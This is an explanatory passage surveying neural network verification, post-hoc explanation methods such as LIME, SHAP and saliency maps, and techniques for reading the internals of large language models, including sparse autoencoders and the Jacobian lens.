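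Verifiers avoid most of these cases. In a small enough region of inputs, many units stay on or stay off throughout, so they need no split. For the other units, verifiers use branch and bound, as GOSDT does. They split on one unit at a time and drop any half where the bound already proves the property.

No known method can verify every network quickly, because verification is NP-hard. A ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values to variables satisfies a list of conditions. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

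### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition measures progress on problems of practical size. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

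Some problems that were once very hard are now routine. When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks within about two minutes each. Four tools also solved a full set of 100 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, though some properties allowed only a single pixel to change. On two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it settled only 123 of 200 problems. The organisers of that set had removed the easy problems, but attention also involves more complicated functions than ReLU. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism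 and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard methods must fit all the weights and bounds on one processor, and they adapt these methods to use several.

A verifier can also be wrong. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set contains almost no false properties, so it can't show whether a tool wrongly accepts them. On other sets, ACT gave 10 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on a chip that rounds, so the verifier's result and the network's behavior can disagree near the limit. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

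A proof also requires the property to be true. On 50 problems about monotonicity in the aircraft networks, four tools found a counterexample every time. A developer who needed monotonicity would have to retrain the network or build the property into it.

Researchers cannot yet produce useful proofs for large language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method intended to certify that GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when the numbers that represent its input change by up to 0.002. Changes of this size may be too small to replace even one word with another. With a safety factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of 50 samples. Doubling the margin removed the false certificates found in testing but lowered the rate to 40%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a lower bound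 on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, rather than trying to cover every input.

### The limits of a formula

Both construction and proof need the requirement to be written as a formula over inputs and outputs, and many requirements are hard to write that way. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns small networks that screen messages to chatbots, for instance to recognise when a user asks if they are talking to a machine. Nobody can write a formula that covers every way of asking that. The designers instead generated rewordings of each question, turned each one into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them. The verifier must prove that the network recognises every point in the box. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. A proof does not cover rewordings outside the box, and a counterexample may be a point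 that matches no sentence.

A wrong formula is a more serious problem, because training enforces it as strictly as a right one. Koklev therefore recommends leaving a variable such as age unconstrained unless there is clear evidence for a direction, because risk can fall with age and then rise again. Test data may not reveal a mistake. On the German data, which had only 300 test cases, even reversing all four signs caused no loss that Koklev could distinguish from chance, and a single wrong sign would probably be even harder to detect.

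## Can a separate explanation of an opaque model be trusted?

A lender may be unable to understand how an opaque model works or prove anything useful about it, but can still run a post-hoc explanation method. These methods typically give each input variable a number, called an attribution, for its contribution to one prediction. Attributions can help a developer find mistakes, but they are much less reliable for predicting what the model would do if the input changed, which is often what a rejected applicant wants to know.

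### LIME: a simple model near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs only the opaque model's outputs. To explain how a classifier sorted a message by topic, the program takes four steps:

1. It makes thousands of variants of the message by deleting random words.
2. It runs the classifier on every variant.
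3. It gives each variant z a weight π(z), which shrinks as the variant gets less similar to the original.
4. It fits a linear model g to the classifier's outputs f, using at most a fixed number of words, so that Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² is as small as possible.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. For a photograph, the program greys out patches instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The problem did not lower the test score because the test messages had the same pattern.

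The result depends on how quickly the weights shrink with distance from the input. Suppose a loan model's estimated risk is flat up to a debt ratio of 40% and then climbs steeply, and an applicant's ratio is 38%. If only variants between 37% and 39% count, LIME assigns debt no effect. With a range of 30% to 50%, it assigns debt a clear effect. Sampling the variants at random also adds noise, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this makes the explanations uncertain. A straight line may also fit the model badly even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the variants and showing it to the user.

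### SHAP: dividing a prediction among the variables

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Suppose a model estimates these default risks:

| | No late payments | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 10% | 40% |
| High debt | 20% | 70% |

An applicant with both high debt and late payments has a risk of 70%, which is 60 points higher than the risk for an applicant with neither. Adding high debt first raises the risk from 10% to 20%, or 10 points. Adding it after late payments raises the risk from 40% to 70%, or 30 points. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so high debt receives 20 points. Late payments add 30 points if added first and 50 if added second, so they receive 40.

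With M variables, the Shapley value of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of variables that leave out i, and v(S) is the prediction when the model "knows" only the variables in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. Ten variables have 1,024 subsets and 30 have over a billion, so software usually approximates the sum. The best-known approximation, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear model as LIME does, but with weights that lead to Shapley values.

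Lundberg and Lee argue for this rule with a uniqueness theorem. Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions: they add up to the prediction, a missing variable gets zero, and a variable's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the variable contributes more. But the theorem assumes that v is already defined. An ordinary model can't run with a variable missing, so the software has to fill in values, and the attributions depend on which values it uses.

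### How the baseline and correlated variables change the answer

The calculation above filled in missing values from a baseline borrower with neither problem. If the baseline borrower instead has high debt but no late payments, the starting risk is 20%. The applicant's debt then matches the baseline's, so the calculation attributes all 50 points to late payments and none to debt.

SHAP usually compares the applicant with a whole population instead. Suppose half of all borrowers have both problems and the other half have neither, so the average prediction is 40%. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes two ways to fill in a missing variable. The interventional version draws it from all borrowers. If only the high debt is known, half of the draws include late payments, and the average prediction is (20% + 70%)/2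 = 45%. The observational version draws only from borrowers who share the known values. Everyone with high debt also has late payments, so the prediction rises from 40% to 70%, and whichever variable is added first gets credit for all 30 points.

| Missing values come from | Starting risk | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A borrower with neither problem | 10% | 20 | 40 |
| A borrower with high debt only | 20% | 0 | 50 |
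| All borrowers (interventional) | 40% | 10 | 20 |
| Borrowers with the same known values (observational) | 40% | 15 | 15 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, and every row adds up to 70%. Of the two population versions, the observational one can credit a variable that the model doesn't use. If the model used only late payments, debt would still get half of the credit, because it reveals whether a borrower has late payments. The interventional version avoids this, but it runs the model on borrowers who don't exist, such as those with high debt and no late payments, and training did nothing to make the model's predictions for them reliable. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the observational version and used the interventional one as an approximation, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the interventional version is now more common.

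### Maps of important pixels and words

An explanation of a neural network can use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with small changes to each input number. A saliency map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. For text, the gradient is with respect to the numbers that represent each word.

A gradient can miss something that mattered. Suppose the output rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is responsible for the whole output. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the input x:

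attribution of variable j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the path.

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full output. Other methods produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it moves back through the network.

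### Do the maps depend on the model?

An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produces pictures similar to a convincing-looking map that highlights the bird in a photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same can't depend on anything the network has learned. In a related test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise meaningless answers.

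Plain gradients changed, and so did the maps from GradCAM, a coarser method that uses the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird in the map, because the method multiplies gradients by the input image.

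Later work found that guided backpropagation's failure on the randomisation test depended partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object and trained separate networks to classify different objects in them. On this task, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified during backpropagation responds to random weights. Researchers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image network and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation.

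However, a method could pass this test by producing a different meaningless pattern for every set of weights. A stricter test would compare each map with the correct one, but nobody has the correct map for a real network.

### When explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based explanation methods. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, the rankings of LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both used the same large patches, but those of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements at work. In 86% of responses to a second study, participants either used an arbitrary rule,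 such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. For example, the function 2x₁ + x₂ has gradients of 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ matters more for a small change. But at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes 10 relative to a baseline of zero, so x₂ matters more by that measure. Krishna and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. On tabular data, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

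*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many conflicts between attributions to assumptions that papers often leave unstated, such as the baseline or the way inputs are altered. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist would help a reader see which question an attribution answers, though that may not be the question the reader needs answered. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the network so that explanation methods agree more. Agreement alone isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods can make the same mistake.

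Explanations can also disagree after a model is retrained. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when variables are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. Their argument is that if one model relies more on income and an equally good model relies more on debt, any fixed ranking of the two variables must be wrong about one of the models. They found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models brought the rate of reversals below 1%, but it reports ties between variables that can stand in for each other. An average is useful to a scientist who wants to know which variables matter in the data, but less useful to a rejected applicant, because only one of the models made the decision.

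Equally accurate models can also have different explanations on data other than loan tables. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained 100 tree-based models and 116 neural networks to predict how a car would act in recorded traffic scenes. Within each type, they found significant disagreement among the explanations of the good models.

### A theorem about guessing

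*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions reveal how a model behaves near an input. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete here means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of one curve per variable, each variable gets the attribution its curve would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

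Suppose two models use only one variable, the debt ratio. Both give an applicant with a ratio of 50% a risk of 30%, and both have an average prediction of 20%. Completeness then requires the debt ratio's attribution to be 10 points in both models. But near 50%, the first model's risk could rise with debt while the second's falls. Paying off some debt would then lower the applicant's predicted risk under the first model and raise it under the second, and the attribution doesn't show this difference.

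The theorem has two main conditions:

- The variable can take a continuous range of values around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

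Suppose a user then tries to distinguish two local behaviours from the attribution alone. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising the first behaviour and specificity the chance of recognising the second. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

which a coin toss also achieves. Both chances refer to the least favourable model in the class, so the theorem doesn't show that attributions fail for a typical trained network.

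Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments with ten networks for each of eight datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising a variable would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The published results cover changes of up to 10% of a variable's range in either direction, and Bilodeau and colleagues found similar results with limits between 1% and 50%.

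### What newer work has confirmed and repaired

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) extends the negative result to more methods. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope could change immediately beyond the input. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because such a tree can change its predictions in tiny regions without affecting the attributions. Both results also hold for any finite number of explanations.

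The same paper also shows that gradients become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the slope can change, and that SHAP does if there is a limit on the tree's depth. A lender could publish such a limit along with the explanation. However, every real model is finite, so some limit always exists, and a very loose one may make the explanation almost uninformative in practice. Günther and colleagues leave open how much information an explanation carries, which is the main unsolved problem for these methods.

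Two kinds of explanation are informative even for arbitrarily deep trees. The first is a rule without exceptions, such as "this model rejects every applicant with a debt ratio above 60% and a FICO score below 550". A rule that holds for only 95% of such applicants doesn't guarantee the decision for any particular one. The second is the closest input that would get a different decision. If the closest approved input differs only in having a debt ratio eight points lower, no smaller change to the file would lead to approval. Most software searches for a nearby example without proving that it is the closest, though a verifier could prove this for a small enough network.

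Scientists often average the size of a variable's SHAP attributions over a dataset and discard variables with an average near zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this can fail and offer a fix. Their counterexample is a function of two variables whose data points all lie on a ring. The function clearly depends on the first variable, yet that variable's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, because the function's values off the ring, where there are no data, cancel out the effect. The fix is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the attributions, so that the average also covers combinations of values absent from the data. They prove that a small average then does justify dropping the variable, even when KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values badly. A large average doesn't show that the variable matters on real data, because it may come entirely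 from combinations that never occur.

### Rudin's case against explanations in high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and similar institutions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that if an explanation always matched the model, it would be a readable replacement and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of defendants misdescribes the model's behavior for the other 10%.

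An explanation model can closely match an opaque model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. For example, a model that predicts rearrest might use age and criminal history but not race. Because these variables are correlated with race, an explanation model could reproduce many of the original model's predictions with a rule about race. Rudin criticises ProPublica on these grounds for concluding from a linear approximation that COMPAS depended on race. She argues that many so-called explanations are "summaries of predictions" and should be called that.

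Other explanations leave out too much. Rudin shows saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and another explaining "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. They show which part of the image the network used, but not how it used it.

Rudin also points to practical problems that no explanation removes. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't correct for it. It also uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of 130-item forms contain at least one error. Rudin's alternative is a rule list that predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check it by hand.

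The dilemma applies to a second model that tries to imitate the first, but not to every explanation, because a statement can be exactly true of a model without describing all of it. The rule without exceptions is one such statement. A Shapley value is another, once someone has fixed the baseline and computed the value in full, but people misread it as the answer to a different question.

### Three replies

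One reply to Rudin is that some tasks have no readable model of equal accuracy. This is true for images, language and some physical measurements, but it is a weak defence of explanations in credit scoring, where the best readable models are almost as accurate as opaque ones. Even where the reply holds, it justifies using an opaque model but doesn't make a saliency map of that model any more faithful, so a hospital with an opaque image model would need other evidence that the model is safe.

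Another reply is that explanations help developers find errors, and the evidence for this is better. One example is the message classifier that relied on "Posting". In the earlier version of the paper, Rudin discusses another, a network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on the images, and concedes that even an explained opaque model would have exposed the problem. Explanations are a good source of suspicions because developers can test a suspicion directly, for instance by covering the word and running the model again. An explanation that reveals nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that the model is sound. The ring example shows that SHAP can give zero to a variable that the function uses, and Günther and colleagues cite work in which dishonest providers manipulated explanations to look harmless. Only experiments with users can show whether explanations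 also improve the decisions of the people who receive them.

The strongest argument for trusting a separate explanation is that some questions about an opaque model have exact answers. Suppose an applicant asks how a loan model's prediction would change if only their debt ratio changed. A model made of trees compares the debt ratio with a finite list of thresholds, so the prediction stays the same between neighbouring thresholds. If there are 500 thresholds, running the model once in each of the 501 intervals shows the applicant's prediction at every debt ratio. This requires no attribution, and the answer is correct however complicated the model is.

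Repeated runs of a smooth model give a reliable answer if there is a known limit on how fast its output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a model responds to a watermark of ten pixels. They assume a particular limit on the slope and look for a change in output of more than 1% when the pixel values change by 5%. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several variables change together. With 500 thresholds each for debt and income, the loan model would need 501² = 251,001 runs for one applicant. This approach also requires someone to know which question to ask, and it shows what the model does but not how the model computes it.

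## What can be read from inside a large language model?

LIME and KernelSHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who has a language model's weights can also record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can often tell whether a particular idea is represented in those numbers, and sometimes whether the model uses it. They can't yet list everything the activations represent, and they disagree about how far away that goal is.

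### The residual stream

At every token, a transformer keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the residual stream as it enters layer l, and aₗ is what the attention mechanism brings in from this token and earlier ones. The last term, mₗ, comes from the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on one token at a time. Each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation.

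*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from the AI developer Anthropic, compares the residual stream to a shared memory. At the first layer, the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the software multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix W_U to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The layers in between carry out the computation that leads to this prediction, and the stream's contents at those layers have no labels.

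Most methods for reading a model's activations look for directions. A direction is a vector w with the same number of entries as the residual stream vector h, and the dot product w · h measures how strongly h points that way.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the residual stream as its input:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects harmful and harmless requests, labels them, runs the model on each one and records h at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits w and b by ordinary logistic regression. Running the finished probe takes almost no extra compute because the model computes h anyway.

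A probe can find only what someone has thought to label. It can also learn the wrong thing, as the classifier that relied on "Posting" did. If the harmful examples are longer, the probe may detect length instead of harm. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in h, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change h along w and check whether the output changes.

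Probes are hard to beat for detecting something known in advance. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons, without using labelled examples, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

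Finding internal features that nobody has labelled is harder. Early studies of single neurons, the obvious place to start, found many that were *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The superposition hypothesis explains this by a shortage of neurons. If a network needs more internal features than it has neurons, it can give each feature its own direction and let the directions overlap. For example, a layer with only two numbers to store three features can place their directions 120° apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, which recovers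 the correct values exactly. If the first two features are present together, each with a strength of 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half their strength.

The arrangement therefore works well as long as few features are present at once. It also works better in larger networks, because two random unit vectors in 5,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.014. But each neuron then helps represent many features, so its activations look arbitrary to anyone who studies it alone.

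A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo the overlap. It converts h into a much longer list f, most of which should be zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that favours short explanations. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one internal feature, and training keeps the column's length at 1. To name a feature, researchers look at the texts on which its fᵢ is largest.

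The penalty also distorts the result. Suppose h contains a single feature with a strength of 1 and λ is 0.2. The value of f that minimises (1 − f)² + 0.2f is 0.9 instead of 1. A feature with a strength below 0.1 disappears. Newer versions reduce this distortion, but the researcher still has to choose how long f is and how sparse it should be. Different choices produce different lists of features, and nobody has the true list to compare them with.

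Researchers who fitted sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights concluded that the usual overall scores often can't show whether an autoencoder has found anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues had run a similar test on saliency maps.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks. Ordinary linear probes did better in the team's main test, recognising harmful requests. The features could still be meaningful, since a method can be useful for discovering unknown features even if it detects known ones poorly. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme were still developing new versions in June 2026 and described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

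### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how the model gets from one to the next. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace that for a single prompt. The researchers first train a substitute for the MLP blocks. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what an MLP block will add to the residual stream instead of rebuilding what is already there. They then run the prompt and hold the attention pattern fixed, along with the scaling factors that the model applied. Under those conditions, each feature's direct effect on a later one is simply

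effect of feature i on feature j = activation of i × connection weight from i to j.

If feature i has an activation of 2 and the weight from feature i to feature j is 0.3, feature i contributes 0.6 to feature j. Drawing the largest contributions as arrows gives a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer. In one example, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph had features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

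That last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute, which makes errors. The graph also doesn't explain the attention pattern, which the method takes as given. Even a perfect graph would explain only one answer to one prompt. Anthropic's researchers said they gained a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from Anthropic's July 2026 paper shows which words the contents of the residual stream tend to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text. It does not need a second network.

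A small change to the residual stream h at layer l and token t alters the final residual stream at that token and at every later token t′. The table of these rates of change is a matrix called the Jacobian. The researchers computed it for 1,000 prompts similar to the model's training text and averaged:

Jₗ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t).

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they skip all the remaining layers and use the matrix instead:

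lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗh)).

Here norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its last step, and softmax turns scores into numbers that add up to 1. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and a person reads the top few words.

Averaging the Jacobian over texts separates what an activation represents from how the model uses it in a particular text. Suppose a direction stands for spiders. In a question about legs, strengthening it might raise the score of "8" by 3 points and that of "spider" by 1. In three other texts, it might raise "spider" by 1 each time and leave "8" unchanged. The Jacobian for the first text would label the direction "8". Averaged over all four texts, "spider" scores 1 and "8" scores 0.75, so the label becomes "spider".

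An older method, the logit lens, leaves out Jₗ and applies W_U directly. It assumes that every layer represents things in the same way as the final layer. The method works well in late layers but less well in earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, fits a matrix for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. The Anthropic researchers found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

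### What the Jacobian lens found

Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

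The vector for "spider" might have contained some of the answer "8". The researchers checked this by swapping either the intermediate idea or the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate idea took effect about 17 percent earlier, so the model seems to use it before forming the answer.

They also divided activations into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part is the closest match they could build from a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. They then swapped each part separately in two tests. In the first, the model named something it had been asked to think of, and a swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five answers. In the second, the model answered 90 two-step questions, and a swap succeeded only if the new answer came first.

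| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the naming test and roughly 10–15% in the questions, yet it accounted for most of the effect. Its influence on naming is partly a result of the method, since the lens selects vectors by their effect on words, but its influence on unspoken steps is more surprising.

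One vector can also affect the answers to several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, the intended answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

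Other tasks hardly depended on these vectors. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the researchers also removed the strongest J-lens vectors at every token. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

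### What the lens misses

Each J-lens vector belongs to a single token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write, such as "reject inference", has no vector of its own. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they just show the next token.

The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. Given text with lines of a fixed width, Sonnet 4.5 broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did so, although they did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. A safety inspector therefore can't rule out something suspicious in the model just because the lens doesn't show it.

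Researchers also partly choose the boundary of the J-space by limiting how many J-lens vectors can be combined. There are more of these vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so without a limit, they could probably reproduce almost any activation.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented a refinement called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. Some tokens contribute very noisy derivatives to the average, so the new method sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and learns a weight for each Jacobian, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. It also uses a different rule for passing derivatives back through the network and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, but they describe the work as preliminary.

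### A workspace is not evidence of experience

The July paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of the human brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run separately and unconsciously. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read, and people can then report it and reason with it.

The paper claims that some of Claude's activations play a similar functional role. The swaps and removals support this, but the match with the brain is incomplete. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and information passes through its layers in one direction instead of circulating. The Spanish example also has a more modest explanation, which is that the model may store the language in two forms, only one of which lines up with the word "Spanish".

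The paper takes no position on the separate question of whether it feels like anything to be Claude, and one of Anthropic's experiments shows why these results can't answer it. Removing the J-space made Claude's description of what it was like to be itself flatter and more mechanical, but it had the same effect when Claude described the experience of a person in an imagined scene. The experiment therefore shows that the J-space helps the model write about experience, whoever is supposed to be having it.

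### Were the neurons readable all along?

Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that single neurons are too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued that this assumption was mostly wrong. Cammarata had helped establish it as one of the first researchers to study the neurons of InceptionV1.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates how many neurons have a recognisable purpose in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the estimate counts each sign separately, as a "pole". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

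The 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has one job or several depending on the threshold. Cammarata thinks most such cases come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

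The neuron that responds to cats and cars gets a similar explanation. According to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron should respond to a plain V and stop responding to a picture of a cat when someone edits out the V.

A second classic example was a circuit in which a neuron for cars fed into several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and a colleague had interpreted it as the network storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, so that a later layer could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained InceptionV1 with more modern architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. Neurons in smaller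 versions represented broader concepts, such as all cars, and didn't mix unrelated ones.

### Tests of the claim about neurons

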